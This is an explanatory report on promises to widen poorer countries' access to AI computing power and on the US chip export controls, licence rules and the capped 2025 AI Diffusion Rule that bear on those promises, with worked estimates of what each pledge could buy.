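# Promises to Share Computing Power with Poorer Countries, and the Chip Export and Cloud Screening Rules They Meet

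## Background: AI chips, rented computing power and export licences

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. People can own it, as chips in a data centre, or rent it over a network. Most of it is in the United States, China and a few other rich countries. Governments, United Nations bodies and companies have made public promises, called compute pledges here, to widen poorer countries' access through money, chips, credits for cloud services or shared facilities. These pledges concern largely the same machines that the United States restricts. US companies design most of the chips, and the government limits who may buy the most powerful ones and, since November 2026, who may rent large amounts of them abroad.

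### What the chips do, and who runs them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using one means multiplying and adding those numbers many, many times. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under US law, an "advanced AI chip" is a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods, or under entry 4A090, which covers computers containing such chips.

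To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts its numbers after each batch, which for a large model takes thousands of linked chips and weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per question, though the total grows with every user. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a local language, for example, falls in between. OECD's *AI compute* grades chips by these uses. Nvidia's H100 (2023) and A100 (2020) suit all of them, the older V100 (2017) suits fine-tuning and inference, and the small T4 suits inference only. A pledge of "compute" can therefore mean very different things. A health ministry could run a translation model on hardware that could not be used to train a leading model.

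Governments operate some of the large clusters of AI chips, and private companies run others for their own use. The rest belong to public clouds, which are commercial services open to any paying customer. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) compares this use of "public" to that in "public house". A cloud customer chooses a region (a group of data centres named after a nearby city) and a type of chip, then sends in data and code. The chip stays in the provider's building. This remote access means a poor country does not need to find the capital and electricity for a data centre, but it leaves the customer dependent on a provider that can end the service. It also created a gap in export controls, because rules on shipping chips do not cover customers who only use them remotely. Closing that gap depends partly on customer screening, the checks a provider makes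 on who is renting chips and for what purpose.

### Measuring chips and training runs

US rules measure the power of a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs at about half the speed, so its TPP is about the same. The formula multiplies by the bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold in entry 3A090, which is 4,800.

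TPP can be added up across chips, so a rule can use it to limit a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule does this with a threshold of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

TPP is a rate. The work that goes into training a model is a total, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single sum on numbers with a decimal point):

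training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, using 8-bit arithmetic. The total is 1,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2,592,000 × 0.4, or about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic the same chips would perform about half as many operations, although their TPP would not change.

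Five hundred chips running for 60 days would reach the same total. A limit in TPP applies to computing capacity, while a threshold in FLOP applies to the total computation used to train a model. A modest cluster can therefore pass a FLOP threshold if it runs long enough, and a huge one used only to answer users' questions may never train a model. Several laws now place duties on developers whose models pass a training-compute threshold, and having few chips does not automatically exempt a country's developers.

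### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the rules on chip exports. An export licence is the bureau's permission for a shipment or transfer. Whether a seller needs a licence is a separate question from how officials will judge the application, though news reports often conflate the two.

Whether a licence is required depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Where one is required, officials assess the application under a review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. In its October 2023 rule on advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) applied a presumption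 of denial to arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It applied a presumption of approval to the other destinations where it required a licence, unless the recipient's headquarters or parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, but sellers still had to apply for a licence.

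A licence requirement is therefore not a ban, but it burdens sellers even when approval is likely. One company or trade group, commenting on the first version of the chip rules, warned that smaller firms would "over-comply" and refuse lawful sales because they could not understand the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rules, but simplified some of them. If the commenter was right, the effect probably falls hardest on small orders from unfamiliar buyers, since the legal work costs about the same for ten chips as for ten thousand.

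Licence exceptions remove the need to apply for a licence when a transaction meets set conditions. One exception from 2025 that is still in force, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive chips for development, production or storage, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It helps server factories but not universities that want to train models.

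The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply these items to any entity whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the entity itself is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that the Chinese operators were concentrated in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Under the licence rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Zambia, just as it would for one in China.

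US law also applies to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so a rule limited to goods leaving US ports would miss most of the trade. The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose key equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chips nearly always meet this test, because their makers rely on American design software and machinery. The controls continue to apply after a chip is first sold. Selling it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to someone else within the same country is a "transfer". Either may need a licence.

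A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content is ordinarily exempt from US export controls under a *de minimis* allowance. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 control on data centres removes this exemption, and that the bureau kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A buyer in Nairobi or Dhaka gains no legal advantage by buying through a reseller in a third country.

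Chips covered by export controls can still be passed to buyers or countries that are not allowed to have them, which is called diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Fear of diversion drives much of the policy towards countries that are not themselves targets of the controls.

### Country Groups

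The regulations sort countries into lettered groups so that each rule doesn't have to name every country. Group A holds partners of various kinds. Group D holds countries of concern, divided by reason: national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). A country can belong to several groups. The 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips going to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. The current licence map adds five countries by name.

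Moving a country to another group changes how it is treated under many rules at once. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which made it eligible for more licence exceptions.

The groups reflect American judgements about weapons and alliances, not how much help a country needs. A very poor country outside the D groups may face no licence requirement for its own purchases. But D:5 contains several of the world's poorest states alongside China and Russia, because arms embargoes are often a response to civil war. Rules written with Chinese AI laboratories in mind therefore also apply to these poor states. The relaxation of January 2026 covered only China and Macau, and left the other D:5 countries under the presumption of denial.

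### How unevenly compute is spread

The best-known survey of the gap is the census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), listed every cloud region, and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there. They also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the cloud companies. They called countries hosting chips suited to training "Compute North", those whose chips suited mainly inference "Compute South", and those with no public cloud AI compute "Compute Desert".

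The North consisted of 17 economies with A100s or H100s, though only the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100. Another 13 economies had only the V100, nine had cloud regions without any of the five chips, and the rest of the world had no cloud region. The labels do not follow wealth exactly, since India was in the North, Switzerland was in the South and Norway counted as desert. But none of the 39 countries with a cloud region was on the United Nations list of least developed countries.

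US export law controls the A100 and H100 but not the V100, so the division between North and South is also close to the legal division between controlled and uncontrolled chips. A pledge that would move a country from "South" to "North" is almost by definition a pledge of controlled hardware.

The same researchers repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (June 2025), adding three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main counts.

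| | October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 2025 (ITPro) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| – in the European Union | 11 | 27 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |

Some of the European rise must come from the added providers. Still, seven more countries had training hardware, though little of the growth reached the poorest regions. South Africa was the only African country in either count. In South America, Argentina, Chile and Peru had each offered V100s in 2023, but only Brazil remained in the second count. Providers may have retired the old chips there, or the counting method may have changed.

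Both censuses count places rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts as much as one with tens of thousands. The people interviewed for the first census expected the American lead to look larger if measured by the actual number of chips, which companies keep secret. Later data support this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States in March 2025 and about 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Stanford HAI estimated the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that adds no compute loses about 70% of its share each year.

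A researcher in a "desert" can rent chips in Johannesburg or Frankfurt if she can pay and the provider accepts her, so the hosting gap overstates the gap in access. It may understate the gap in control. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. US companies also operated 48% by value of the non-US projects that Richardson and colleagues reviewed, a rough figure based on public announcements. A government has some legal authority over the data centres it hosts, but so does the operator's home government.

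The supply of chips outside American control is also small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Owning chips may also be the wrong aim for the countries with the weakest electricity grids. The Tony Blair Institute judged in *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) that national facilities may not be feasible in the short term in places such as Chad and Sudan, and recommended shared regional compute or access through international organisations. Both options would mean renting computing power, or something close to it, and the newest US rule addresses renting.

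The US government says it wants both. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of that rule, committed the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against US security. (Under an executive order, US texts of late 2026 call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI.) Controls can defeat a pledge by blocking the promised compute or delaying it until the chips are out of date. The promised compute can also end up with the users whom the controls were meant to exclude. Can a state promise wider access and also restrict who gets it, while avoiding both outcomes?

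## What has been promised to poorer countries

Whether export controls interfere with a pledge to share computing power depends first on what the pledge requires anyone to supply. Most pledges don't require anyone to supply anything, and governments instead encourage investment, announce a target, or offer to match donors with recipients. When a pledge includes a sum of money, it is often unclear who will pay it.

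### The Global Digital Compact

The broadest promise is in the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology that the UN's member states adopted by consensus in September 2024. The Compact is annexed to a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty would. Paragraphs 60 to 63 concern AI capacity, mainly in developing countries. In them, governments "encourage" international partnerships that widen access to models, data and compute, and "promote" cooperation to support several things, including "affordable compute resources".

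Governments here promise to encourage and promote partnership and cooperation. None of them commits to providing any chips or cloud time, and they set no quantities or deadlines, so a government that did nothing after 2024 would be hard to accuse of breaking its word. They also don't define "affordable". At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, renting one H100 costs about $1,800 a month, which is a small expense for a European laboratory but more than a year's income per person in many of the least developed countries.

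In paragraph 63 of the Compact, member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and submit them to the General Assembly, according to the United Nations page that tracks the Compact. The options had to be voluntary, so they could not include compulsory dues from member states. The page lists the action as "Completed" because Guterres submitted his report before the September 2025 deadline. The action required only a report, so its completion does not mean that any country has gained access to compute.

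### The Secretary-General's financing plan

In that report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, A/79/966, 2025), Guterres divides countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" and argues that each needs a different kind of finance, since investors expect little return in the lowest tiers.

| Tier | Computing power | Likely finance |
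|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Limited, with unstable electricity and unreliable connections | Domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic, in universities or government institutions | Domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or high-performance clusters of middling size | Philanthropy mixed with development banks and public-private partnerships |
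| 3, "AI-enabled" | National platforms and access to advanced cloud systems | The same mix, with a growing private share |
| 4, "AI developers" | Enough to train large foundation models | Private equity and debt |

The tiers have no numerical boundaries, and Guterres does not list the countries in each. He expects the two lowest to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. For these he recommends starting with a small amount of local compute supplemented by rented cloud services, and adding larger national facilities later.

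The aim for tier 0 is a "minimum irreducible" capacity, the least a country needs to start using AI independently. It has six parts: skills, compute, data, models, a national AI strategy and international collaboration. Guterres does not specify how much compute. He says the size may vary with population, income and need, but also that it should be similar in scale everywhere at first, which is odd for a group that would include both small islands and countries of 100 million people.

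The size of this floor is easier to judge from its intended uses, which are to let officials try out AI in public services, universities train people, and local firms adapt existing models instead of building new ones. These uses are mostly inference and fine-tuning. The older V100, which the United States does not control, suits both, so a country could probably reach a good part of the floor without any controlled chip. But old chips use more electricity for each calculation, which matters a good deal where the grid is weak, and they have too little memory for many newer models unless several work together.

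To pay for the minimum, Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some towards tier 2. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent panels would assess projects. The proposal gives no breakdown by country or purpose, so estimating what the fund could buy requires assumptions. One could assume that a quarter of the money goes on compute, with the rest shared among skills, data and models, and that an installed H100 costs $40,000, including its server and networking. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable, but a first group might be nearer 30.

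| Countries sharing the fund | Compute budget for each, $1 billion fund | Compute budget for each, $3 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | $2.7 million (68 H100s) | $8.2 million (204 H100s) |
| 30 | $8.3 million (208 H100s) | $25 million (625 H100s) |

These figures leave out the costs of electricity, buildings and staff, so the real numbers would be lower. Even without these costs, no country's share reaches the November 2026 rule's threshold of roughly 758 H100s. The sums are small enough that rules on very large clusters would seldom matter to a single recipient. Rules that depend on the destination would still matter, because a seller needs a licence to send even one H100 to an arms-embargoed country.

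Every source of money in the plan is optional. Governments and philanthropies would supply most of it, and large technology platforms might add 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion from the platforms would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. Guterres is encouraged by the airline ticket charge that funds Unitaid, a global health agency, and has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. At that pace, about $130 million a year, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years.

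He also suggests bonds, modelled on those that finance vaccines. Donor governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the proceeds are available at once. These pledges are the closest the plan comes to an enforceable promise, though only once a government has signed them. Donors could still be repaying investors long after the chips had become obsolete. A third idea is for creditors to cancel debt if the borrower invests an equivalent amount in AI infrastructure and skills. That would free money the borrower already owes, but it would still have to find someone to sell it the hardware.

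Paragraph 57 covers help in kind, with companies providing services at cost or below market rates. These would include compute credits (prepaid time on a cloud provider's machines), and a matching mechanism would pair the services with countries able to use them. In return, the companies would get access to new markets and talent. The help would come at the recipient's request and fit its national AI strategy and "shared normative commitments", a phrase Guterres leaves undefined. By his figures, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024, so many of the intended recipients would have to write one before being matched with a donor. The paragraph also includes compute for "experimental purposes", which suggests modest amounts.

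Guterres does not discuss export controls or chip licences in the report. The only licensing he mentions is the fee for using proprietary AI models. Member states had asked him about finance, which partly explains the omission. But he covers other practical obstacles, including electricity, connectivity, skills and competition between funds, and a refused chip licence can also stop a project.

The omission could also do some harm because of how the fund would pay out. Guterres favours performance-based grants like those of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pay a country as it reaches agreed milestones. If one milestone were a working national cluster by the end of the second year, and officials in Washington took a year over the licence, the country would miss the milestone and might lose its next payment for a delay it could not control. Pausing the deadline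 during licence review would fix this, as would accepting rented compute as an alternative, but the plan includes neither provision.

### From a target to a fund

Guterres issued a report in July 2025, but turning it into a fund has been slow. That September, at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, he said he would soon begin consulting member states and potential funders, according to the UN text of his speech. He mentioned computing credits and shared regional centres among the possible methods.

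In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres put the target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue and announced no contributors. The money would go toward skills, data, "affordable computing power" and inclusive ecosystems.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said there that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). By his figures, the $3 billion target equals about two days of that private spending. He said he would "shortly submit" recommendations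 for the fund to the General Assembly. The recommendations were still to come eleven days later in Shanghai, Eastleigh Voice reported in *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

The Geneva meeting raised no money. In their summary, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs list computing power among the "persistent divides" between countries and call sustained investment essential, but they don't ask any country for a specific amount. The co-chairs released the summary on 8 September, and the next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

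On 19 September, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) still referred to the fund as "proposed". Its author, Emrys Schoemaker, works on digital technology at the United Nations University and was describing what the next Secretary-General will inherit on 1 January 2027. Two years after the Compact, the UN had a target and a design, but no fund through which to spend money on compute. Export controls did not cause this delay. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing at the 3.3-fold annual rate that Stanford HAI measured, it grew roughly elevenfold in those two years. A pledge loses value as that stock grows, whether it is delayed by export licensing or by a lack of donors.

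One related effort has got further. More than 20 member states have nominated centres to a UN-supported network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity-building. The network is meant to share knowledge and widen access to training. This is useful to a ministry that has compute and nobody who can run it, and much less so to one with the opposite problem. (The UN's scientific panel on AI, a separate body, also has AI capacity within its brief.)

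### Promises outside the UN fund

The largest sum is a $60 billion fund to build AI "ecosystems" across Africa, which the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to establish in Kigali in early 2025. That is 20 times the UN's target and would average about $1.1 billion for each of Africa's 54 countries. Under the summit's declaration, the money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources. The fund is therefore more a plan to raise money than a donation, and private investors will want a return.

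Guterres noted in the United Nations report that many aspects of such announcements were still preliminary, and that in several cases nobody had clearly identified where the money would come from. He did not say which cases. He added that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, recent announcements might miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, ten of them least developed countries.

Governments at the India AI Impact Summit, where Guterres announced his target, endorsed a declaration that took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The Charter is a voluntary, non-binding framework for promoting access to basic AI resources. It commits no money, and a company or state can support it without changing what it charges or whom it serves. The Charter may still give later deals a common vocabulary. As a pledge to share computing power, it is about as strong as paragraphs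 60 to 62 of the Compact.

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) through an agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that it sits outside the UN system. Its founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its objectives. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software, which are worthwhile but do not supply compute.

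President Xi Jinping's offer, made the next day, was more concrete. The Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026) reported that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and would develop international centres for cooperation on applying AI. That is an average of 1,000 training places a year for all developing countries together. Unlike most pledges, the training offer specifies a donor, a quantity and a date, and it does not require a chip export licence. The centres could matter more for compute, depending on what hardware they contain and who owns it.

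Togo, Sudan, Iran, Vietnam and Brunei signed up to WAICO on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 signatories within a month of its founding. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* also reported that the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and the American camps. If officials sent such a letter and acted on it, a poor country that joined for the Chinese training places could get worse access to American hardware. The licence rules do not mention WAICO membership, but officials have discretion in case-by-case review, and a government deciding whether to join cannot know how they will use it.

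The United States mostly offers to sell AI technology to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which directed the Department of Commerce to set up a programme to export "full-stack" AI packages. A group of companies proposes a package that combines chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications in fields such as health care or farming. The group names the countries it wants to sell to and explains who will build, own and run the data centres. Selected packages can receive federal support, including loans, loan guarantees and help with feasibility studies.

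The order sets no total sum and reserves nothing for poorer countries. Companies will probably propose packages for customers who can pay. The poorest countries may be served late, because private investors already find the returns in the two lowest tiers too low for the risk, according to Guterres's report. Federal loans could change that for some projects, but the country would then owe money for hardware that quickly becomes outdated.

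The order is clearer than the UN texts on export controls. Every proposal must comply with US export controls and with policies on end users. Packages are therefore not exempt, and a company that wins federal support may still have to apply for a licence. The advantage is that the government can examine the seller, the buyer and the owner of the data centre early, when problems are easier to fix. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes a G20 ministers' statement of September 2026 on innovation policy and workforce development as the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO. Chinese representatives also joined the consensus on that statement, so it is hard to read as a rival offer of compute.

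Schoemaker is sceptical of this competition. Bodies such as WAICO and the US-led Pax Silica, which coordinates AI supply chains, choose their own members. He argues that states with little to trade must accept compute and standards "on terms the recipient cannot set", and calls this "dependency with better access". He is right that these states have little bargaining power. But dependent access may still be a large improvement for a hospital with no compute, and the UN alternative, which would give poorer states a vote, had nothing to distribute when he wrote.

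Smaller schemes try to bring users and suppliers together. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Italian government launched the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in 2025, after Italy's presidency of the G7. It works with African partners on compute, data and skills, chiefly by connecting local firms with companies and institutions that can provide these. UNDP is mainly a broker, and the terms of each offer depend on whoever owns the machines. In a United Nations (2026) transcript of the Geneva dialogue, UNDP's chief digital officer, Robert Opp, describes the problem as one of "affordable and available access to compute power". Availability is a separate problem from affordability, since a fund can subsidise a price but cannot by itself make a provider accept a customer.

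Countries can also pool their resources. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", whose members share machines and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Another is Africa's AI factory initiative, which develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. Local pricing protects universities from exchange-rate changes. Even with a discount, a university that budgets in shillings or kwacha but pays in a foreign currency can lose a large part of its computing time when its own currency falls.

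### Money, chips, credits and shared facilities

The controls that apply to a pledge depend on the form of help it offers. Several of these promises combine forms or leave the choice for later, so they appear more than once in the table.

| Form | Pledges | Where US controls and provider checks apply |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Global Fund for AI; African fund; US federal loans | When the recipient buys chips or rents compute |
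| Chips | US export packages; purchases with grants or loans | At each export, reexport or transfer of a controlled chip |
| Credits | Paragraph 57 of the UN report; cloud services in US packages | When the provider accepts the customer, and when the amount rented is large |
| Shared facilities | Regional centres in the UN plans; compute coalitions; possibly China's centres | When chips reach the host, and again when users elsewhere log in |

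Money is the most flexible kind of support for the recipient. Chip controls do not stop a donor from sending a grant, and a ministry can spend it on uncontrolled chips, cloud time, staff or Chinese hardware. But grants of the same size can differ in value. Suppose the UN fund gave $8 million each to Sudan and to a country outside the D groups that faces no licence requirement. The second country could order H100s as soon as it had a supplier. Sudan is under a US arms embargo, so its supplier would have to apply for a licence, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial. A donor who reports only the sums disbursed would miss this difference.

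A donated chip needs a US licence in the same cases as a sold one, even if the donor is not American. A European university that wanted to give its used A100s to a university in Khartoum would need US permission, because it would be reexporting controlled items. It could give V100s much more easily. Donors therefore have an unfortunate incentive to give away chips that are too old to be controlled, since this avoids most of the paperwork.

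Cloud credits give users access to chips without moving the chips. Until November 2026, this kept most credits outside chip export controls, and credits are still the simplest way to provide small amounts of computing power. At $2.50 an hour, $1 million buys 400,000 hours on an H100, enough to run about 46 chips all year. That is far below the 758 H100s mentioned above, but a team training a model might prefer to use the same credits to run 758 chips together for 22 days. The dollar value of a credit grant is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reach a capacity limit. The customer's identity and location also matter, and a provider may turn down a small laboratory it finds hard to check, even where the law permits it to provide access.

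Shared facilities make economic sense for the poorest countries, which could keep one well-run cluster busy more easily than several small ones. They also combine the difficulties of the other forms. The host needs the chips, so the export rules for its territory apply. Its neighbours use those chips over a network, so the operator has to know who they are. Pooling also raises the number of chips at a single facility. In the estimate above, each of 92 countries could buy about 204 H100s from a $3 billion fund, but four countries together could buy about 815, which is more than 758.

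Ownership can matter even more than size, because a sale can require a licence based on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. If a Chinese state company owned one of Xi's application centres in Ethiopia, American chips for it would need the same permission as chips for Shanghai. But the ultimate-parent rule would not require a licence if an Ethiopian university owned the centre and China paid for the building and the training, though Ethiopia's country group or the chips' intended use could still require one.

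## The 2025 US rule that capped AI chips by country

In its last days in office, the Biden administration published limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could receive. The limits were part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, though sellers had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so no official ever applied the caps. The design still matters for compute pledges because it is the fullest attempt so far to ration AI chips worldwide, and its drafters had to decide how many chips were too few to pose a concern.

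### Three tiers of countries

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, unless an exception applied. Earlier rules had required one only for certain countries and buyers. The bureau was mainly worried about diversion, because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. It also wanted to keep the largest clusters, which could train leading models, in places where theft and misuse were less likely.

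The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: ten members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence after signing a certificate. The seller had to file that certificate with the bureau only if the recipient's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The bureau chose these places for their safeguards against diversion and for an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI in line with US and allied interests. All of them are rich, and the rule contained no procedure for other countries to apply to join.

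The rule changed nothing for the bottom tier, which was Country Group D:5 and Macau. Officials would still presume denial of license applications. Poor states in this group, such as Sudan, could not use any of the exemptions described below, even for a single chip.

All other countries were in the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this tier at about 120 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, India and Brazil, but also Switzerland and Poland. Almost every poorer country that was not under a US arms embargo was in it. Many of these countries had previously needed no licence, so on paper the rule left them worse off. The bureau nevertheless described the rule as consistent with US support for global development, and cited the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

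### The cap, and how a government could double it

Each middle-tier country could receive up to 790 million TPP of licensed chips over the three years from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap was a running total, not a yearly quota. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and a chip that failed or left the country made room for another. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its cap, then refuse further applications.

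The cap was the same for every middle-tier country, whatever its population. India could have had one licensed H100 for about every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counted chips by destination, so a European company that opened a licensed data centre in Nairobi would have used part of Kenya's allowance. The bureau reserved no share of the allowance for ministries, universities or local firms, and gave the host government no say over who used it.

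The bureau meant the cap to be large enough for users to train any model short of the frontier, and it was generous. A government that put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. The same rule controlled the export of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for models trained with more computation than that.

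A government could raise its cap to as much as double, or 1.58 billion TPP (nearly 100,000 H100s), by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The bureau would then add the country to a published list, which was empty when the rule came out. The rule did not specify what the assurances had to contain, so governments would have had to negotiate them with the United States. A company could also start the process by saying in its licence application that it wanted more chips than the cap allowed and naming the foreign officials whom Washington should contact. A small state with little bargaining power might have reached US officials fastest through an interested supplier.

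### The exemption for small orders

Most poorer buyers would never have needed to think about the cap, because the rule's Low Processing Performance exemption let them buy modest numbers of chips without a licence.

1. **Check the recipient.** It could not be in an embargoed country or Macau, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The usual bans on military and other prohibited uses still applied.
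2. **Check the amount.** One recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Orders from all sellers counted towards this total.
3. **Get a signed statement.** The recipient had to state that it knew which exemption the seller was using, that it would not pass the chips to a prohibited user, and that it had not already used up its yearly limit.
4. **Notify the bureau.** The seller had to email a copy of the statement within 30 days of shipping. For any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 202 H100s, it had to notify the bureau beforehand. The recipient had to send its own notice once it reached the yearly limit.

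The seller never had to wait for permission. The annual allowance was also large, since 1,700 H100s would cost $68 million at the $40,000 per installed chip assumed earlier. A recipient that used the full exemption for three years would have had about 5,100 chips. These chips apparently didn't count towards the country's cap, because the bureau planned to track the cap by adding up licensed chips, and exempt chips needed no licence. If so, ten unrelated recipients could have brought in as many chips through the exemption as the whole country could receive under licence.

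The exemption had a flaw that would have mattered most to small buyers. It covered only chips that the seller exported directly to the final owner, not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. A university in Dhaka that bought its servers from a local dealer, as small institutions often do, would have had to order from abroad or ask the dealer to apply for a licence. A Kenyan university could not have used the exemption to pass its used chips to another university in Kenya, although a German university could have used it to send them there.

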